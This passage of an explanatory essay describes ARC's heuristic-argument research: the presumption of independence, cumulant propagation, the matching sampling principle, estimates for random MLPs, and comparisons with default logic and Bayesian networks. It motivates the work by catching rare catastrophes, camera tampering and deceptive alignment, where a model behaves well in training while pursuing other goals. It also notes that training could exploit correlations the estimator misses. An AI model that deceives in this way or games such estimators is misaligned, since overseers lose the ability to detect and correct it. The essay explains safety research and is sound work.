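Anyone who has a trained neural network's weights can compute its output for any input, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Developers therefore run the network on a sample of inputs and assume that it treats the others similarly. ARC wants to estimate the network's average behaviour from its weights instead, using heuristic arguments. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) set out the idea, introducing it with the example of prime numbers, which mathematicians have long studied with such arguments.

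### Twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians believe there are infinitely many such pairs, but this is very hard to prove. 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes the closest result as of early September 2026, a proof by OpenAI's GPT-6 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186.

Estimating how many twin primes there are is much easier. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Up to a million, that is about one in 14. We start with no reason to think that x being prime makes x + 2 more or less likely to be prime, so we multiply the two probabilities as if the events were independent. This gives a probability of 1/ln²N for each x, and about N/ln²N pairs in total. Christiano and colleagues call this step the presumption of independence.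 In general, we estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] until an argument relates X and Y. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

We can check the estimate for N = 1,000,000. Primes are more common among small numbers, so adding up 1/ln²x for each x is more accurate, and gives about 6,250 pairs. The actual number is 8,169. The estimate is too low largely because it ignores that if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for multiples of 3 reduces the estimate by a quarter. If x and x + 2 were independent, the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but it is actually 1/3. Each larger prime makes a smaller correction. Together, the corrections raise the estimate by 32 percent to about 8,250, which is within 1 percent of the actual number.

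Now suppose we want pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime. The first step is the same and again predicts about 6,250 pairs below a million. Until someone notices that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, the argument gives a probability of 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many such pairs. The correction for the prime 2 then multiplies the estimate by zero. In fact, the only such pair is 2 and 3.

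Christiano and colleagues intend the probability to cover only chance, not the kind of mistake that gives a false statement a probability of 1. For example, the argument predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which shouldn't be shocking. The probability leaves out the possibility that somebody will find a relationship that changes the whole calculation. Christiano and colleagues call this second kind of uncertainty defeasibility, and they offer no way to measure it.

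Some relationships are much harder to find than the one between odd and even numbers. One example involves the whole-number solutions of a³ + b³ = c³. If we presume independence, we expect infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, with about one for a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time. The absence is actually explained by a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. A careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from smaller ones in this way, and since there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

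The crude argument can also give a better answer than a great mathematician's conjecture. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. Presuming independence suggests that there are infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### A program that takes arguments

Mathematicians use judgement to decide which of these arguments to believe. Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that could do this, which they called a heuristic estimator. They compared it to a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and reports whether the proof works. If the proof fails, the checker doesn't report whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity and a set of heuristic arguments, and always returns a best guess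 of the quantity's value. It needs to accept several arguments at once because none of them is final. If Alice gives a reason to raise the estimate and Bob gives a reason to lower it, the estimator has to combine them.

Writing G(X | π) for the estimate of X given a set of arguments π, they asked for six properties:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- **Linearity.** G(aX + bY | π) = a G(X | π) + b G(Y | π).
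- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone who can prove that X is at least 0 can give the estimator an argument that keeps its estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments it receives.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone.
- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π) × G(Y | π).

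These requirements are modest, but MYCIN's formula would have failed the fifth because it counted a copied news report as new evidence. The fourth and sixth are still informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six properties.

Estimators that lack some of these properties are easy to find. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint. Let A and B be two complicated quantities that are each either 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. The estimator gives 1/2 to each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These products always add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2, so the estimator violates linearity. Presuming that A and B are independent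 and each equally likely to be 0 or 1 would give 1/4 to each product.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately left out one attractive property, that more arguments always bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of A + B + C starts at 0. A proof that A = 1 should move the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chooses which proofs to present can exploit this.

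### A circuit with a shared gate

Such a program is hard to start building in number theory, so Christiano and colleagues proposed the simpler test of estimating how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1 when each input is a fair coin toss. A Boolean circuit takes inputs that are 0 or 1 and combines them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is.

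Their example has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃. With names added for the gates in the middle, it is

N = XOR(z₁, z₃)

left = AND(OR(z₁, z₂), N)

right = AND(OR(z₂, z₃), N)

output = XOR(left, right)

The simplest estimator works through the gates in order and treats the two inputs of each gate as independent:

| Gate | Estimated share of 1s | True share of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Each OR gate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
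| N | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Left and right, each | 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output | 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 | 2/8 |

The estimate is 47 percent, but the true value is 25 percent, because only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), make the circuit output 1.

All of the error comes from the last step. The left and right gates both depend on N, so they tend to be 1 together. Both are 1 on 16/64 of the inputs, rather than the 9/64 expected if they were independent. An argument that accounts for this correlation gives the exact value. The output is 1 when exactly one of the two gates is 1, so it is 1 on 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 16/64 = 2/8 of the inputs.

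With three inputs, you can try all eight cases. With hundreds of inputs that is impossible, and calculating the exact share is as hard as exact inference in a Bayesian network. The network in Cooper's hardness proof was a circuit of this kind. Running random inputs through the circuit gives a good estimate of the probability of a common event but not of a very rare one. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. A short argument can sometimes distinguish them, for instance by showing that the output is 1 only if 256 apparently unrelated gates are all 1.

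### Tracking cumulants

The repair to the circuit used a fact about a pair of gates. Cumulant propagation, the best general method that Christiano and colleagues had in 2022, tracks such facts systematically. It works on circuits that add and multiply real numbers and whose inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

Take the product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so presuming independence gives an estimate of 0 × 1 = 0. The true average is 1, because z₂ appears in both factors and the average of z₂² is 1. The covariance of two quantities measures this connection. It is defined as

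Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]

Here it equals 1, and adding it to the first estimate gives the right answer.

Products of three quantities also need a term for what the pairs do not explain:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z)

The last term is the third-order cumulant. We need it for cases like the bell that rings whenever two tossed coins match. If we write heads or a ringing bell as 1, and tails or a silent bell as −1, the three averages and three covariances are all 0, but the product of the three numbers is always 1. The third-order cumulant is therefore 1. There are cumulants of every order, and the first two orders are the means and covariances.

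Cumulant propagation moves through the circuit one gate at a time, computing the cumulants at each gate from those at earlier gates. A circuit with 1,000 gates has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, so tracking every cumulant soon takes too much computation. In this scheme, a heuristic argument is a list of the cumulants worth tracking, and the program sets every other cumulant above the first order to zero. This extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups.

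Setting unknown cumulants to zero can produce impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z are bits that are each 1 half the time, and a program has recorded that Y agrees with X 95 percent of the time and with Z 95 percent of the time. The program doesn't track X and Z as a pair, so it sets their cumulant to zero, which implies that they agree only half the time. Whenever the three bits are not all equal, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the bits are not all equal in (5 + 5 + 50)/2 = 30 percent of cases. X and Z disagree in 50 percent of cases. Y therefore differs from both of the others in 30 − 50 = −20 percent of cases.

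Christiano and colleagues give a version of this example with continuous variables, in which the estimated average of a square is −1.2. A square is provably never negative, so cumulant propagation does not respect proofs, the only one of the six properties it lacks. The method can also return values below 0 or above 1 for Boolean circuits. Christiano and colleagues rejected replacing negative estimates with 0 because this throws away information and breaks linearity.

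A better default for the three bits is to assume that X and Z are independent given Y. X and Z then agree 90.5 percent of the time, and Y differs from both in 0.25 percent of cases. A Bayesian network encodes this assumption when it has Y between X and Z and no arrow joining X and Z. Christiano and colleagues thought that an assumption of this kind was probably right for covariances, and it takes only moderately more computation. They knew of no fix for higher-order cumulants that avoided an exponential slowdown.

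### What ARC wants the estimates for

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is mainly concerned that an AI system may behave well in every test and still do something catastrophic later. Its November 2025 post *Competing with sampling* describes a simple scheme for preventing this. A second program, the catastrophe detector, labels each of the system's outputs as catastrophic or not, and developers train the system to make the probability of a catastrophic output as small as possible. The detector might be wrong, but even if it were perfect, developers would have to estimate a probability that could be far too small to measure by sampling.

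Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the structure of the network that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see one case, but only about three million to estimate the conditions separately. Estimating them separately depends entirely on the claim of independence. If the conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, so a developer who relied on the smaller figure would need a very good argument for independence.

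ARC's other aim is to learn why a network produces its answers. Suppose a network predicts that a camera will show a smiling person. It may predict this because someone in the room will be smiling, or because somebody will tamper with the camera. The prediction looks the same either way, but the calculations behind it differ. A heuristic argument that explains the network's usual predictions through real smiles might fail to explain a prediction that depends on tampering, and that failure would be a warning.

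Most people who try to look inside networks want an explanation that humans can understand, but a large network may not have one. Formal verification doesn't depend on human understanding, but it requires a proof, and proofs are hard to find even for simple properties of small networks. ARC's arguments would be formal, like proofs, and uncertain, like human explanations. An argument could be as long as the network and just as unreadable, because only the estimator would need to process it.

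### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

The six properties did not determine what makes an estimator good, so ARC looked for further conditions. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating any of them, we can guess 4.5 for each digit and 20 × 4.5 = 90 for the sum. If we then work out that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. After all twenty calculations it reaches the true value, 78. Now ask the estimator, before the first calculation, what its estimate will be afterwards. The answer should be 90. If it could already tell that the estimate would rise, it should have raised it. In symbols, if Π′ is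 a part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

A second, stronger condition says that the estimator's error on one quantity should not be predictable from its estimates of any other quantity.

Expected values obey laws of this form, but the conditions turned out to be hard to use for heuristic estimators. A program could satisfy the equation by recognising any question about its own future estimate and repeating its present one, without being any better at estimating. The equation also puts the estimator's own code inside the quantity to be estimated, so it gives little guidance on how to handle a simple circuit.

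Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that refers only to actual errors. It requires that an estimator's errors over a collection of similar problems average zero and be uncorrelated with certain easily computed predictors. For products of normally distributed variables, they proved that finding the right estimator of a simple form is as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle. They also tested the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries, and found that the estimator that met the condition sometimes estimated a negative permanent for a matrix whose entries were all positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

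### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reorganised its research around the more concrete question of whether an estimator could be as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. It had previously asked which abstract properties an estimator should have and, by its own account, had no particular standard for deciding when a method was good enough.

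Sampling is a demanding standard. If we run a network on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of a single output, however complicated the network is. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this is always achievable without relying on the sample being representative. For every type of network there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a fairly short explanation of their structure, such that the estimator

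- takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network,
- has a squared error no larger than sampling would have, and
- is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator has to deduce its answer from the structure of the network and may never assume that inputs it has not tried behave like those it has. Suppose an initial argument suggests that the average output is 0, and the estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has outputs for only those 100 inputs and no new argument about the rest. A sampler would answer 1, which is very probably closer to the true average. ARC replies that if the network does output 1 almost everywhere, there is a structural reason, and an explanation that includes this reason would let the mechanistic estimator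 answer 1 as well.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives an example where it works better not to extrapolate from a sample. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) gets a score of 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 1,000 numbers picked at random have a total score of 50. Sampling treats the other numbers as being like these, so its estimate is 50/1,000 = 0.05. A mechanistic estimator treats the scores as independent and balanced, so it counts the other numbers as zero on average, and its estimate is 50/2³⁰, which is practically zero.

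The mechanistic answer is much closer here. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the total of the scores up to N grows barely faster than √N, about as fast as it would if each score were a coin toss. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026.

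ARC uses examples to argue that explanations should always be good enough to match sampling. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a circuit with 100 inputs outputs 1 half the time, but the circuit actually does so 49 percent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that if the difference is too large to be chance, something must cause it. Several gates might share an input, as in the small circuit above, and the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to list the inputs that matter, because the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations itself. The argument is persuasive for these two cases, but it assumes that every gap resembles one of them, which nobody has proved.

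The first statement of the principle allowed an explanation to contain the right answer, which the estimator could copy. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the estimator to use a single explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

It also matters whether anyone can find the explanation. In another version of the principle, a second program tracks the network during training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking about as long as the training. Developing a system would then cost about twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

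### Wide random networks

The first full test on neural networks came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper used cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights over normally distributed inputs, and the method outperformed sampling. MLPs are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n table of weights, then applies a fixed function to each result. The number n is the width of the network. A common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

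In the first layer, each neuron receives a weighted sum of independent normal variables. This sum is itself normal, with mean 0 and a variance equal to the sum of the squared weights. If the variance is 2, the average after ReLU is 1/√π, or about 0.56, which we can calculate without running the network. From the second layer on, the inputs are no longer normal or independent, so the algorithm describes them by their cumulants up to some order K. It carries the cumulants through each weight matrix by ordinary algebra, and through each ReLU by approximating the function with polynomials.

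This works because two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated. Their covariance is typically around 1/√n, so terms that multiply several covariances are tiny. A neuron's covariance with itself, however, does not shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues calculate the cumulants that involve powers of the same neuron more carefully. With this and one further correction, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped falling with width, and the method no longer did as well as sampling.

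Their main theorem compares the time needed to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Running one input through the network takes about n² steps per layer, and sampling needs 1/ε² inputs:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² |
| Best version of cumulant propagation | n/ε² |

The new method is thus faster by a factor of n, but the theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
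- The weights are independent random draws, and the error is an average over such draws.
- The function in each layer is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to other functions.
- The target ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². For less precise estimates, they proved only that the method matches sampling.

The theorem also ignores constant factors, so it gives no guarantee for a network of any particular width. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the method on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, taking the average of 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion) as the true answer. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the method had lower error than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

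Depth makes the problem harder. At the same width, the advantage over sampling was around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then raise this bound 16-fold for K = 4. They measured the advantage in arithmetic operations rather than seconds. Their code spends most of its running time on minor steps that hardly add to the operation count, so the advantage in practice is smaller until someone writes a faster version.

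The results on rare events matter more for ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer to output whether a number exceeded 3, and compared cumulant propagation with sampling at a budget of 5,695 samples. If an event has a probability of one in 570,000, that many samples will miss it 99 percent of the time, giving an estimate of zero. The other 1 percent of the time, the event usually appears once, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30 percent for events this rare. It outperformed sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller.

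### Trained networks

All the networks in these comparisons had random, untrained weights, so they could not do anything useful or dangerous, and the rare event was a large number in the last layer. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, and the inductive step would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes them. He expects that step to be much harder.

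When a network's weights are random, complicated relationships among many neurons are unlikely, so the presumption of independence is nearly right. Training adjusts the weights for their combined effect, which can create the relationships the presumption leaves out. ARC had already encountered a form of this problem in 2025, in networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights. If those weights can take any values, the largest cumulants may be of high order, and an algorithm that tracks only the low orders would miss them. ARC reported substantial progress on this case but no full solution.

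Wu and colleagues tried a small amount of training. Because their estimate changes smoothly with the weights, they could adjust a network to improve the estimate directly, without using any examples. They trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable once the weights were no longer random.

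If the same could be done for a large system, training could respond to a danger that had never occurred in any example, which ordinary training cannot do. Hilton hopes a good estimate would also expose deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals.

For trained networks, ARC plans to split the weights into a structured part, which an explanation describes, and a remainder that the estimator can treat as random. One reason to build the explanation during training is that it may be impossible to extract from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no practical analysis of the finished network would yield an explanation, but a program that had monitored the training might still produce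 one.

Much of this work remains to be done. The 2026 overview says that ARC has no "single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". Real inputs are also difficult to handle, because nobody has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. The proposal is to learn the distribution of inputs from samples, since nobody has optimised the world's questions to deceive us, and to keep the analysis of the network itself mechanistic. The plan to detect answers that a network reached for the wrong reason, as in the camera example, is mostly on hold. According to the overview, nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

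ARC has since put more effort into the project. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director announced a six-month push to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and to use them to detect misalignment. The director called the plan "an ambitious bet".

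## Which side heuristic arguments resemble

Heuristic arguments make assumptions by default, as Reiter's rules do, and they produce numbers, as Bayesian networks do. Christiano and colleagues cite neither Reiter nor Pearl, and a brief search found nobody who has compared heuristic arguments with either method. The comparison here is therefore new, and critics have not yet tested it.

The nearest precedent comes from Pollock, whose theory of default reasoning had trouble with the lottery paradox. In *Probable Probabilities*, he argued for the same presumption of independence as ARC. He held that we can reasonably assume statistical independence when we have no information to the contrary, and that new information can defeat the assumption.

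### Independence as a default rule

In Reiter's notation, the presumption would look roughly like this:

estimates of E[X] and E[Y] : X and Y are unrelated / E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]

The rule requires only a lack of evidence that X and Y are related. McCarthy's circumscription similarly presumes as few abnormalities as possible. In ARC's heuristic arguments, the abnormality is a correlation that nobody has argued for.

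The difference lies in the middle part of the rule, the justification. Reiter requires it to be consistent with the whole extension. For a Boolean circuit, this test would rule out every false claim of independence, because the circuit's definition fixes its output for every input and so logically implies whether two gates are correlated. But the test would save no work, since checking consistency could mean trying every input. A useful estimator has to presume independences that a longer calculation would refute. ARC therefore requires only that the arguments presented so far give no reason to think X and Y are related, though nobody has defined "reason".

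In 2022 the test of success was also close to the one default logicians used. Christiano and colleagues started from informal arguments that mathematicians already find convincing, each with its estimate. A good estimator should accept a formal version of the argument, return about the same estimate, and keep to it even when someone adds misleading arguments. This test only makes sense for examples where a large revision would be very surprising. In one example, they asked how likely it is that some 256-bit input to SHA-256 gives all zeros. SHA-256 is a function used in cryptography that turns its input into 256 random-looking bits. It is easy to find arguments that shift the estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but one that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking. They planned to keep a large private set of such examples, so that nobody could write the expected answers into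 an estimator.

They also took a random sample from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments and had no formal standard for rejecting bad ones.

Researchers on default logic had used examples about penguins and Quakers in the same way, and they disagreed about the right conclusions. There is more evidence to guide intuition in number theory. Anyone can check a guess about twin primes by counting them up to a million, but there is no similar way to check whether a program should conclude that Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist.

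### Two arguments about one quantity

Default logic handles a conflict by allowing two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A heuristic estimator has to return a single number, so it needs a way to merge conflicting arguments.

Christiano and colleagues worked through an example about graphs, which can be pictured as n towns joined by one-way roads. Each road has a number called its weight. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town exactly once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its roads. The task is to estimate the total weight of all such trips, which is extremely hard to calculate exactly for a large map.

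There are (n − 1)! possible round trips. If the average weight of a road is W, the simplest estimate treats each trip as n roads picked at random:

S₀ = (n − 1)! × Wⁿ

For five towns and an average weight of 2, this gives 24 × 32 = 768. But every trip leaves each town exactly once, so it is better to multiply the average weights of the roads out of each town. If these are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the estimate falls to 24 × 18 = 432. Every trip also enters each town exactly once. If the roads into the towns have average weights of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, multiplying these gives 24 × 24 = 576.

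Both arguments are reasonable, and they give different answers. When some weights are negative, the answers can even have opposite signs. For positive weights, Christiano and colleagues merge them by presuming independence again, this time between the two corrections. The first multiplies the original estimate by 432/768 and the second by 576/768. Applying both gives

432 × 576 / 768 = 324

The merged estimate beat both of the others on many kinds of random map, but it did much worse than even S₀ on maps where a few roads carry most of the weight. It is calculated as if n roads were drawn at random, with heavier roads more likely to be drawn, and as if "one road out of each town" and "one road into each town" were independent conditions. Both conditions fail if the same road is drawn twice. Heavy roads make repeats common, so the conditions tend to fail together and the merged estimate is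 too low.

The fix is to assume independence only among draws without repeats, which means dividing by the probability that no road repeats. (The paper's formula divides, but the next sentence describes the step as multiplying.) Christiano and colleagues report that this usually gave a significantly better estimate than either argument alone.

Henrion had repaired his apple network in much the same way, by adding a node for the common cause behind a failed independence assumption. Christiano and colleagues follow a general rule from Terence Tao here. If two events have an obvious correlation and nobody suspects a further one, the rule is to treat them as independent given whatever causes the correlation.

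A similar assumption would produce a number for Nixon. Suppose that 90 percent of Quakers, 10 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of the whole population are pacifists. Suppose also that being a Quaker and being a Republican are independent, both among pacifists and among everyone else. Being a Quaker then multiplies the odds of pacifism by 36, from 1 to 4 up to 9 to 1. Being a Republican divides them by 2.25. The odds for someone who is both are

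1/4 × 36 / 2.25 = 4

or a probability of 80 percent. Pollock's *Probable Probabilities* defends a function that takes the same three probabilities as its inputs.

It is debatable whether this improves on two extensions, which at least show the user that the rules conflict. A figure of 80 percent looks the same whether it comes from this calculation or from a survey of Quaker Republicans.

### Choosing which arguments to present

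Reiter had once rejected theories whose conclusions depend on the order of derivation. The order of the arguments doesn't affect a good heuristic estimator, but the choice of arguments does. Suppose a total is the sum of 900 numbers with no visible pattern, and 300 of them are 2 and 600 are −1, so the total is 0. The estimator starts at 0, and each argument is a calculation of one of the numbers. Someone who reveals only the 2s can raise the estimate to 600.

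A debate does not solve this. If one side argues for a high total and the other for a low one, each revealing one number per round, the estimate after 300 rounds is 600 − 300 = 300, because the first side's numbers are twice as large. It returns to 0 only when the second side has revealed all the remaining numbers. Christiano and colleagues give a version with infinitely many terms, in which the true total is finite but the debate drives the estimate to infinity. They also describe a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, for which well-chosen arguments can keep the estimate swinging between nearly −1 and nearly 1 forever.

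A Bayesian would treat the choice of arguments as evidence too. If someone who wants a high estimate has no better argument, that is a reason to lower the estimate. Christiano and colleagues agree, but a heuristic estimator cannot use this evidence because it makes no assumptions about where its arguments come from. They believe the problem affects only "poorly behaved" quantities. They wrote that it "would call into question the entire project" if it also affected ordinary ones.

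The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) present plan has no debaters, but developers would train the network to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. This training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including one that exploits a correlation the estimator has missed. In its 2026 overview, ARC therefore asks for an estimator that is robust to adversaries.

### Correlations on a list

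Cumulant propagation is much closer to a Bayesian network than to default logic. Its list of correlations to track plays the role of the arrows in the network's graph.

Unlike the tables of a Bayesian network, the items on the list may be inconsistent with one another, which is how cumulant propagation produced a negative probability for three bits. The default that fixed that example, independence given the variable in between, also works for longer chains of quantities. Christiano and colleagues at ARC favour it because it corresponds to the distribution with the highest entropy, the one that adds the least information to what the program tracks. When the tracked pairs form a tree, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of quantities. As of 2022, they didn't know how to extend it to other patterns. Pearl's message passing also began with trees, in 1982, and the exact methods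 that later handled loops could take exponential time.

The test of success for heuristic arguments has also become more like the one for Bayesian networks. Since 2025 ARC has compared the error of its estimators with that of sampling, so people who disagree about a method can test it, whereas in default logic no experiment could decide whether penguins inherit wings from birds.

Christiano and colleagues use networks of causes as an analogy. Reasoning forwards in such a network means computing the probabilities of later variables from earlier ones. Reasoning backwards means inferring an earlier variable from a later one by Bayes' rule. On their account, sampling is backward reasoning, because we see a circuit output 1 many times and infer that something in its structure makes it do so. They want an estimator that works only forwards, from the circuit's definition to its behaviour.

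A Bayesian network with that restriction could predict symptoms from a disease but could not diagnose the disease. Explaining away would also be impossible, since it is an inference about causes from their effects. Pathfinder, QMR-DT and the printer program all inferred causes from effects, so ARC has left out the ability that contributed most to the reputation of Bayesian networks.

### MYCIN's formula in an OR gate

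The simplest estimator for circuits, which treats the inputs of every gate as independent, has more in common with MYCIN. For an OR gate whose inputs are 1 with probabilities a and b, it computes

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Multiplied out, this is a + b(1 − a), exactly the formula MYCIN used for two rules that support the same conclusion.

The estimator also fails for the same reason as certainty factors, since both treat dependent inputs as independent. If we connect one coin toss to both inputs of an OR gate, the formula gives a 3/4 probability that the output is 1, but the output always matches the coin, so the true probability is 1/2. MYCIN made the same error when it counted a copied news report as new evidence and raised 0.6 to 0.84. The estimator is exact if every input and every gate feeds only one later gate, and certainty factors likewise needed a network without two routes between the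 same points. A neural network is about as far from this condition as possible, because each neuron usually feeds every neuron in the next layer.

In Pearl's terms, the simple estimator is extensional, since it computes the number for a compound from the numbers of its parts. But an argument can correct it. Someone who notices that both inputs are the same coin toss can add their covariance, 1/4, to the estimate of how often both are 1. MYCIN had no way to enter such a fact, so a doctor who noticed that two findings overlapped could only rewrite the rules.

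### The circuit as a network

Christiano and colleagues' small circuit lets us compare the methods on one problem. Its gate N is 1 when the coin tosses z₁ and z₃ differ. The left gate is 1 when N is 1 and at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1. The right gate is 1 when N is 1 and at least one of z₂ and z₃ is 1. The output is 1 when exactly one of the left and right gates is 1.

As a Bayesian network, the circuit has three variables without parents. These are the coin tosses, and each outcome of a toss has probability 1/2. The gates' probability tables contain only 0s and 1s, because a gate's inputs determine its output.

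Now look at the cases where N is 1, so that exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1. If z₂ is 1, the left and right gates are both 1 and the output is 0. If z₂ is 0, only one of them is 1 and the output is 1. The output is therefore "not z₂" whenever N is 1, and it is 0 whenever N is 0. N does not depend on z₂, so

P(output = 1) = P(N = 1) × P(z₂ = 0) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

An estimator that learns these facts one at a time takes an odd route to the same answer. Suppose it always treats the left and right gates as independent, given whatever shared causes it knows about:

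| What the estimator takes into account | Estimate |
|---|---|
| No shared causes | 30/64, or 0.47 |
| Both gates depend on N | 1/2 × 3/8, or 0.19 |
| Both gates also depend on z₂ | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125 |
| When N is 1, z₁ and z₃ differ | 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25 |

In the second row, when N is 1, each gate has a 3/4 chance of being 1, so treating the gates as independent gives a probability of 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 that exactly one of them is 1. The third row adds a true and relevant fact that nobody chose to mislead, yet the estimate moves away from the right answer. Tao's rule reliably improves the estimate only when the known causes account for all of the correlation, and here z₁ and z₃ still matter.

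A default reasoner needs the definition of the circuit and the rule about independence. With Reiter's full consistency test, it also needs enough time to work out the true answer, and then the default adds nothing. With a weaker test, it needs an exception for gates that share a cause and another rule to supply a number when the exception applies.

A Bayesian network needs only the gates and a probability of 1/2 for each of the three inputs. Exact inference accounts for the correlation automatically, so nobody has to specify it. This is easy with three inputs, but it may take impractically long for a circuit with hundreds of inputs and many loops.

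A heuristic estimator needs the gates, the same three probabilities and a hint, such as "track how often the left and right gates are both 1" or "look at what happens when N is 1". Given a good hint, it can do a short calculation instead of a long one, but someone or something has to find the hint first.

### Knowing a correlation and computing it

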